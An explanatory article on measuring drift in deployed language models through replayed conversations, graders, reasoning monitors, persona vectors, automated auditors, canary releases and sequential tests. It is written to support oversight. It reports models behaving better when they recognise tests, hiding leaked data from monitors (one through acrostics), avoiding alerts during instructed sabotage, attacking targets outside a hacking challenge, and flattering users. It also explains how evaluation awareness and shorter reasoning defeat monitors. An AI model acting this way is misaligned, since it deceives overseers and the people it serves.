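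Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users ask. However, people probably used these successive models in much the same way, and a release that adds a powerful new tool could change users' requests far more.

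Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use, and for the typical category they varied more during that time than from one model to the next. OpenAI was editing system prompts and other settings meanwhile, so it is unclear how much of the change came from users. A developer could find out by replaying a fixed set of conversations through the current system every week. If both the live and replayed rates rise, the system has drifted, but if only the live rate rises, users' requests have probably changed.

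### Whether a model can recognise a test

The third assumption behind the software methods was that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. This is true of an address form, but a language model with evaluation awareness can recognize a test and behave differently.

Williams and colleagues gave whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was 98.9 to 100 percent. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing school assignments.

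The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, which means thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer. They found it in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.08 percent of replayed ones and 62 percent of tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its developers).

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had written. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation with an older model and might detect the change in style. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how test-like one another's conversations looked. About 11 percent of the variation in the scores depended on which model had written the conversation. Replacing up to the last nine messages with newly generated ones did not remove the effect. The clearest differences were between models from different companies, so the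 differences between successive models from one company may be smaller.

Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to separate 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat that company's older ones. The scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider whether they are being tested unprompted or act on it.

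OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Transformer, an AI news outlet, mentions of possibly being in a test were much more common in Astra's reasoning than in that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not strong evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Familiar work gives a model less reason to suspect a test, but OpenAI still names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

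Making a test more realistic doesn't always stop a model from recognising it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding sessions for the UK's AI Security Institute. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could pick the simulated session out of a pair only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the tests much more easily. Replay avoids this problem for requests that users already make, but it can't show what a model would do with an opportunity that no user has yet given it.

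### If a model behaves well only when it believes it is in a test

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests that the model recognises).

An old version might misbehave in 1 percent of real cases but behave well in the half of its tests that it recognises, so the developer measures 0.5 percent. If a new version misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases but recognises 90 percent of its tests, the developer measures 0.2 percent. The measured rate falls by more than half even though the real rate has doubled. A developer that chose between checkpoints on this score would pick the worse one, and it could make the same mistake when choosing a version to roll back to. This would undermine the second premise of the argument that drift is correctable,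 which is that the developer can measure how the present version differs from an earlier one.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming made covert misbehaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from models recognising that they were being tested.

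A replay test can tolerate some evaluation awareness, as long as it is the same in replays and in live use. If a model takes 5 percent of the conversations in each setting for tests and behaves better in those, the replayed rate is still a fair forecast of the live one. The method fails if a model can tell replays from live conversations and behaves differently in them, which it might do without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using only a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models studied.

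### What replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure misbehaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

The graders can miss things too. Some kinds of dishonesty are easiest to detect in the model's reasoning, where it may write that it doesn't know something it is about to state as fact. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If this continues, the rate of dishonesty measured by replay could fall because the graders are missing more of it.

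In Deployment Simulation, the candidate writes only one reply, and no user answers it. Longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. But some faults might build up over a conversation, as when a chatbot gives in a little more each time the user pushes back. Testing a single reply could miss this, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies.

Agents are harder to replay because they use tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and by the time of the replay those files and computers have changed. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, a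 copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

A judge model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6 percent when the imitator had none of this help. This suggests that developers can solve much of the tool problem when they have records this complete. OpenAI had the full state of the code for these sessions, but developers often won't have that for their customers' systems.

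Outside researchers, who have no access to a company's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour in about 64 percent of cases.

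Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. The old conversations even led GPT-5.1 to hack the calculator at a rate similar to the live one. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat therefore gives outsiders a rough way to compare models on ordinary conversation, but they would still need live rates from the developer to check the forecasts.

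### Replaying a system that has memory

A replay keeps the history fixed and changes only what comes next. If the system has memory, that history includes notes that an older version wrote. Suppose a coding assistant noted in March that a user works in security and dislikes having to explain requests. In June, the developer replays this user's latest request through a new version, with the notes in place. The result shows how the new version responds to the old version's notes, which is useful because it will start with those notes when it is deployed. The result doesn't show which notes the new version would have written, or how it would behave after months of relying on its own notes.

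To learn that, the developer would have to start with an empty memory and run the whole three months again. But the user's recorded messages were answers to the old version. If the new version had asked a question in March that the old one didn't ask, the user would have written something else, and the rest of the recording would no longer fit. Another model could play the user, much as one played the tools in OpenAI's experiment, but its mistakes could accumulate from session to session. The forecasts from single replies don't show how large those errors would be. The developer also has to give the new version a separate copy of the memory, or the replay could change the notes that the live assistant reads the next day, as in Google's example of the shared cache.

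Replay is better suited to testing whether stored notes have already changed a system's behaviour. The developer can run the same requests through the same checkpoint with and without a user's notes, repeating each request enough times to average out random variation. If the assistant grants 5 percent of dangerous requests with the notes and 2 percent without, the notes are responsible for the difference. If the developer has kept dated copies of the notes, it can repeat the test with each copy to find when the change began.

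## What to measure when nothing crashes

Once a new version is live, the developer has to watch how it behaves in real use. In ordinary software, most failures produce a signal that monitoring software counts, such as a crash, an error code or a slow response. In the online shop, the signal was a jump in failed orders.

A chatbot that has started to praise every business plan still answers in two seconds and returns no error code. The fourth assumption, that failures produce a signal, doesn't hold when a model's disposition changes, so developers have to build a signal themselves. They can grade live replies, read the model's reasoning, measure its internal activity, use automated testers or monitor complaints.

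### Graders on live traffic

The most direct substitute is to run a grader on a random sample of real conversations, which gives a rate, such as 10 cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 this way on about 700,000 replies from its second and third weeks of use.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, which makes even a small grading error important. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 replies help someone commit a crime. The grader catches all 10, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies. There are 99,990 harmless replies, so it produces about 100 false flags, and only 9 percent of the 110 flagged replies are real cases. In general,

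measured rate = real rate × catch rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate.

The measured rate here is 11 times the real one, but it can still reveal a change if the grader's errors stay constant. The table shows the results per 100,000 replies when those errors stay constant and when they change.

| | Real cases | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| New version is worse, grader error unchanged | 20 | 100 | 120 |
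| New version is worse, false-alarm rate falls to 0.09% | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| New version is no worse, false-alarm rate rises to 0.11% | 10 | 110 | 120 |

In the second row, the 10 extra flags match the 10 extra cases, because the 100 false flags appear in both versions' totals and cancel out. In the third row, real cases have doubled, but the total number of flags hasn't changed. In the last row, only the grader's error has changed, but the result looks the same as if real cases had doubled.

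The grader's error can change even if the developer never modifies the grader. A new version might add more warnings to its answers, which could make the grader less likely to flag harmless ones. Or more novelists might start asking for help with crime scenes. After OpenAI changed some of its graders, Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's older test results to compare them with newer ones.

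False flags also increase the amount of data a developer needs, because their number varies by chance. With the same 80 percent power and 5 percent false-alarm risk, detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 takes about 235,000 replies per version with a perfect grader and about 1.8 million with the grader in this example.

Real graders can be much better than this. OpenAI's grader flagged extremism in 0.8 of every 100,000 live GPT-5.2 replies. That total includes false flags, so the false-alarm rate for extremism can't have been much above 0.0008 percent. The same reasoning gives a looser limit for fabricated facts. The grader flagged about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for these, and the total alone doesn't show how many flags were false.

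A team can estimate the share of false flags by reading a sample of the flagged replies. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the grader misses half of the 10 real cases, a person reading unflagged replies would find about one in every 20,000. A more practical method is to plant known examples of misbehaviour among the real conversations and count how many the grader catches. OpenAI uses synthetic cases to check its monitor for coding agents.

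### Reasoning that reveals less

A model's final reply often doesn't show whether it misbehaved. If an agent reports that it couldn't solve a problem, it may have tried and failed, or underperformed on purpose. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, sometimes shows which. Developers therefore give this text to a monitor, another model that looks for signs of misbehaviour, and count how often it finds them.

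Williams and colleagues tested how much their graders depended on the reasoning. Their forecasts of misaligned behaviour rates, based on WildChat's public conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115), and the reasoning probably matters more for some kinds of dishonesty than for others.

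OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors were worse at detecting its misbehaviour. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the models' reasoning.

OpenAI measured monitorability by giving a monitor either the model's reasoning, its actions or the full record, and asking it about what the model had done. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the reasoning. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and much of the gap closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. A few differences remained. In one test with health questions, a planted change in the input shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave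 seemingly independent grounds for them in its reasoning.

When the monitor saw only the actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding things. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models odd rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. A model with this much control could leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor, though in some cases Astra tried to evade it just because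 it knew about it.

Drift is hard to measure when the grader's error can change between model versions. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than about 47% of its catch rate for Sol, Astra's behaviour hadn't improved.

That probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The severe category covers behavior such as deleting stored data without permission or switching off monitoring, which usually leaves evidence in the actions too. When OpenAI instructed models to secretly sabotage its code, a sensitive monitor built for that test and given the full record caught almost all of the sabotage.

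A developer can correct for the change by measuring the monitor's catch rate separately for each version. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's severe misbehaviour and 60 percent of Astra's, the real totals would be about 81 and 57 cases, an improvement of 30 percent rather than the 53 percent calculated from raw flags. The correction is only as good as the cases used to measure the catch rate, and instructed sabotage may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Tracking the average length of the reasoning takes almost no effort, and a sudden fall means that flag rates from before and after may not be comparable.

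### Measuring a trait inside the model

While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, depend on the text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which use activations to measure a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, the procedure needs only a plain description of the trait. For sycophancy, it works like this:

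1. A model turns the description into pairs of instructions. One of each pair calls for flattery and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The developer averages the activations for the flattering answers, averages those for the other answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector, a direction that runs from less flattery to more.
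4. To compare two versions, the developer gives both the same ordinary prompts and calculates how far the average activations have moved along that direction. This distance is called the projection.

For a persona vector v,

shift = (new average − old average) · v ÷ length of v.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the flattering answers average (4, 5) and the others (1, 1), the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model's average on ordinary prompts by (0.6, 0.8). The shift along the persona vector is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) ÷ 5 = 1, a fifth of the distance between the two kinds of answer. If fine-tuning had moved the average by (0.8, −0.6), the model would have changed just as much, but the shift along the persona vector would be zero. This shift measures movement only in the persona vector's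 direction, so the developer has to know which traits to look for.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on data meant to make them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. How far a model shifted along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the trait showed in its answers, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The vectors for the other traits also partly tracked the change, so a shift may be a more reliable sign that something has gone wrong than of which trait has changed. The textbook describes later work that built ten vectors from the Big Five, a standard model of human personality, and found that adding and subtracting them combined traits.

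These results come from models that researchers had trained to behave badly, and slow drift in a commercial product could look different. The measure also needs access to the model's activations, which outside testers usually lack. A vector from one model can't be reused in another that was trained separately, because the same position in the list of activations may stand for something else. Fine-tuning a model may also make its old vector represent the trait less well, so the developer should occasionally extract the vector again and check it against graded answers.

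Persona vectors can also steer a model. Subtracting the sycophancy vector from the activations while the model runs makes it less sycophantic. But the subtraction also directly lowers the activations' projection onto that vector, so the projection is no longer independent evidence of how the model behaves.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor creates its own situations, so it isn't limited, as a grader is, to those that users happen to create. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a short scenario, called a seed instruction. In one, an AI financial adviser finds a file showing that its owners will change its instructions the next day to make it favour risky investments.

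One model, the auditor, plays a partner in a wealth management firm who is consulting the adviser, and makes up the files and tools. The model under test, the target, responds. If the target refuses something, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model, the judge, picks out the important passages and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.

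In the first published comparison, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about half as high as earlier Claude models for cooperating with misuse, and far lower for encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic expected Sonnet 4.5's scores in the more extreme scenarios to be slightly too low, because the model often recognises tests.

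The scores depend heavily on which scenarios the researcher chooses, so Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. Such comparisons are enough to detect drift if the scenarios, auditor and judge stay the same. The scores are still fairly noisy, however. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 also rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, which suggests a bias towards its own family. And because the auditor adapts to each answer, two versions never get exactly the same test, which loses some of the benefit of pairing.

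Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. These changes make old scores harder to use, so a developer who upgrades has to run the anchor version again. The same year, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

Petri's transcripts are often easy to tell from real use. In the first version, auditors playing human users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Petri transcripts then passed as the real one in 32.8 percent of comparisons, up from 4.6 percent. How often models cheated on their coding tasks didn't change significantly, so the less realistic tests may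 have been roughly accurate for this behaviour.

A small change in a scenario can greatly change the results. The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks occurred in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. An audit like this can reveal behaviour that ordinary traffic might not show for months, but neither rate is an estimate of how often it would happen in real use.

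### Complaints from users and staff

People who use a system every day often notice a change before any test detects it. Someone who has given a coding assistant the same kind of work for months knows how well it used to do, and can report that something is wrong without knowing what.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs caused worse answers, which users began reporting in early August 2025. At first the reports looked like normal variation in user feedback. They stood out only in late August, after they had persisted and become more frequent.

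The same thing happened in 2026, when Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude in early March and at first could not reproduce the problems through employees' use or its evals. Several separate changes had each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. One was a bug that repeated on every turn for the rest of a session and made Claude seem forgetful. A test that stops after a single reply would probably miss it.

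Complaints can take a long time to become convincing evidence of a fault, as a rough calculation shows. A product with a million daily users might normally get 1,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100. If a new fault affects 2 percent of users, and one in 200 of those affected complains each day, that adds 100 complaints a day, which is within normal daily variation. After two weeks there are 1,400 extra complaints. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of a two-week total is only about 374, so the increase is hard to dismiss as chance. In practice the days aren't independent, because a popular post about Claude getting worse can prompt thousands of people to look for faults.

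Breaking complaints down by product, model version and type of task can reveal a fault that barely affects the total. Staff can attach the full transcript and settings to a report, which makes the fault easier to reproduce. But there are far fewer staff than users, and they may be running a different version or setup from the public's. Some faults are easy to measure once somebody has complained about them, as when word counts showed that a model kept mentioning goblins.

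Some kinds of drift produce hardly any complaints. When an assistant becomes less likely to refuse dangerous requests, the people it helps are pleased, and anyone they harm may never learn that an AI system was involved. Sycophancy also draws few complaints, and can even earn more thumbs-up ratings.

### Which signals can trigger an automatic decision

The shop's release software could roll back automatically because failed orders were easy to count and the old version provided a direct comparison. The rate at which a grader flags a fairly common behaviour can also trigger a rollback, if the same grader scores both versions over the same period. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 replies per version, which a busy chatbot can collect within minutes.

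The limit has to allow for the number of things being measured. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in its forecasts. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, every check would produce one false alarm on average, and a developer that checked every hour would repeatedly roll back good versions.

Individual flags are a poor basis for shutting down a whole system. OpenAI rates misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action seems to be part of a larger misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm, so an automatic shutdown would have been wrong every time. OpenAI's monitoring instead pages its security team about the most urgent alerts, and people can then stop the work. Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert at that level in tests where OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage. Pausing a single task is a more reasonable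 automatic response, because a false alarm then delays one user by a few minutes.

A large shift along a persona vector can trigger an automatic hold on an unreleased checkpoint for more testing, since the delay does little harm. The same shift is weak grounds for withdrawing a live version unless graded answers have changed too. Someone also has to read the transcripts behind audit scores, and Anthropic says Petri is no substitute for careful human review. A surge in complaints can automatically trigger an investigation, but people have to work out which change caused it. Several changes overlapped in Anthropic's 2026 case, so undoing the most recent one might have left another in place.

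## Canary releases: comparing a small group with everyone else

When flags or complaints rise after a release, the new version may be the cause, or users may have started asking for different things. A canary release helps a developer tell which, because the canary and control groups run at the same time and a change in what users want affects both alike. Replaying recorded conversations first takes less effort and exposes no users to the new version, but it can't show how people respond to it.

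### Running a canary

Google treats a canary as a kind of A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions to different groups at the same time and compares the results. It works like this:

1. The team decides how much traffic the canary gets, and for how long. The canary has to receive the usual variety of requests, but a team that releases every day can't run each one for a week. Google also advises against running two canaries at once, because their effects can mix.
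2. The team runs both versions side by side and records every measurement separately for each.
3. It compares a few measurements, such as the share of failed requests and the response time. Google suggests a dozen at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users notice.
4. If the canary is clearly worse, the team goes back to the old version. Otherwise it continues the release.

Sending a new version only a small share of traffic limits the damage if it is faulty. Teams often set a reliability target, and the failures it allows are called the error budget. Suppose a website gets a million requests a day and its team aims to answer 99.9 percent of them. The error budget is then 1,000 failures a day, or 30,000 a month. If a faulty new version fails on 20 percent of requests and every user gets it, it uses up the month's budget in less than four hours. If 5 percent of traffic gets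 it, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 percent, and the budget lasts three days.

The small share also makes the fault easy to miss. An overall failure rate of 1 percent could look like ordinary noise, so the team has to count failures by version. A developer could set a similar budget for a chatbot's misbehaviour, but while failed requests are all about equally serious, one reply that helps someone commit a murder is far worse than a thousand that flatter the user.

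Google considers it risky to switch everyone to the new version and compare results before and after, because time itself is one of the biggest causes of change. After a Monday release, for example, the team might be comparing a working day with a weekend. The problem is at least as serious for chatbots, since misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT changed even while a single model was in use.

### How Google automates the verdict

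Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release software puts the new version on some machines, then specifies which machines are the canary, which are the control and what period the service should compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data.

The service then runs a series of checks. Each check compares one measurement, such as the crash rate, between the two groups, using a statistical test to determine whether the canary is significantly worse. If any check fails, the whole release fails. The service returns only a pass or fail, with no probability attached, so the release software can act on the result without interpreting it.

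The one exception is that the service ignores a failure that is normal for that program, based on its record of how the program's checks usually turn out. This prevents many false alarms, but if a team keeps retrying a bad release, the service can eventually classify the bad behaviour as normal.

The service also tests only whether the canary is worse than the control, not whether either is healthy, so it can miss slow drift. If 20 releases in a row each raise a chatbot's rate of misbehaviour by 5 percent, every one may pass, although the final rate is 2.65 times the original. Google recommends setting absolute limits as well, partly because a fault in the canary can affect the control too.

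### Why repeated checks need a different test

Developers check the results repeatedly so they can stop a bad release as early as possible, but each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If an ordinary statistical test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when developers run it once, the risk rises to about 19 percent when they run it at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first bad result.

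According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), Netflix's canary software used tests designed to run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to find problems early. Netflix therefore developed sequential tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often developers check the results.

A simple sequential test shows how this is possible. Suppose a canary and an equally large control group are running, and a grader flags misbehaviour in both. If the new version is no worse, each flag is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version misbehaves twice as often, two flags in three will come from the canary. The test begins with a score of 1 and updates it after every flag:

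- a flag from the canary multiplies the score by (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3;
- a flag from the control multiplies it by (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

The developer stops the release if the score reaches 20. When the two versions are equally good, the multipliers average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the developer checks after every flag.

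The test also stops sooner when the fault is worse. If misbehaviour rises from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 180,000 replies in each group. If it rises to 100 cases, the average is about 13,000. In *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek developed more general tests for counts like these, including the number of errors from each version in a canary.

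If the new version is fine, the score may never reach 20, and the test could go on forever. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian add a second stopping rule, which ends the canary once the team can be confident that any difference between the versions is too small to matter. With this rule, the team can also calculate in advance the largest sample it could need.

### Rare behaviour

Many of the worst things a language model can do are too rare for a short canary to show. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

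1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, n has to be about 3 ÷ p. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, that means about 300,000 replies, and a single case doesn't show whether the new version is any worse than the old one. Comparing two rates usually takes more replies. The table uses the same standards as before, 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and assumes a perfect grader and one planned comparison.

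| Old rate | New rate | Replies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 24 million |

A canary usually has a much larger control group, which helps a little because the control's rate is known almost exactly. With 5 percent of traffic in the canary, detecting the rise from 10 to 20 takes about 161,000 canary replies. A chatbot that writes ten million replies a day would collect these in about eight hours. A specialised assistant that writes 100,000 a day would need a month, and its developer would probably want to release another change by then.

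These figures also assume that the replies are independent, but a user who gets one bad reply is more likely than others to get another, perhaps because they keep asking the same kind of question. If each user contributes 20 replies with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the canary needs nearly twice as many replies. Sequential tests can have a similar problem. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports a simulation in which standard sequential tests could produce too many false alarms when users contributed several measurements each.

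### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

A developer can learn more from each prompt by running it many times, because a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call the chance of compliance, here 1 in 10,000, the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large release often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they tried to predict how high those probabilities would get as the number of prompts grew.

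They found a fairly regular pattern. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is a factor of 3/4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Riskiest prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
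| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

The method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release something dangerous.

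A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and with only ten data points, a few unusual prompts can shift the forecast a lot. The releases in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a popular model answers billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their requests when they find something that works.

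Most of the experiments measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. In a more realistic test, the team generated at least a million replies for each substance, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the text. The method therefore doesn't always save computing power. Its advantage is that no user has to receive the bad reply first. A developer can use it to help decide whether a known danger is too great for a canary release, but not to discover a behaviour that nobody has defined.

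### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these statistics help if the canary measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model praised bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

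OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and trained it on more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

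For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to small groups of users. One candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

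The results of the offline tests, which OpenAI runs before any user sees a model, also looked good in general, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model, which the company calls a vibe check, and some said this one felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss it.

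OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it on Friday. Users immediately complained, and some shared absurd examples. In one, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

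### Why the test group approved

A customer in the online shop knows something has gone wrong when an order fails, but someone told that their business plan is brilliant may just believe it and give the answer a thumbs-up. The fault therefore caused some of the small test group's approval. OpenAI had used users' ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked, so the same bias affected both steps. A larger test group would have reduced the random error in the result but not this bias.

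Experiments support this explanation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had been right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Many described sycophantic versions as objective or fair.

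The same pattern appears in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied Claude conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions to the AI. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for either got more thumbs-up ratings than average. The study was observational, so it can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. Still, a developer who chose a version by its ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

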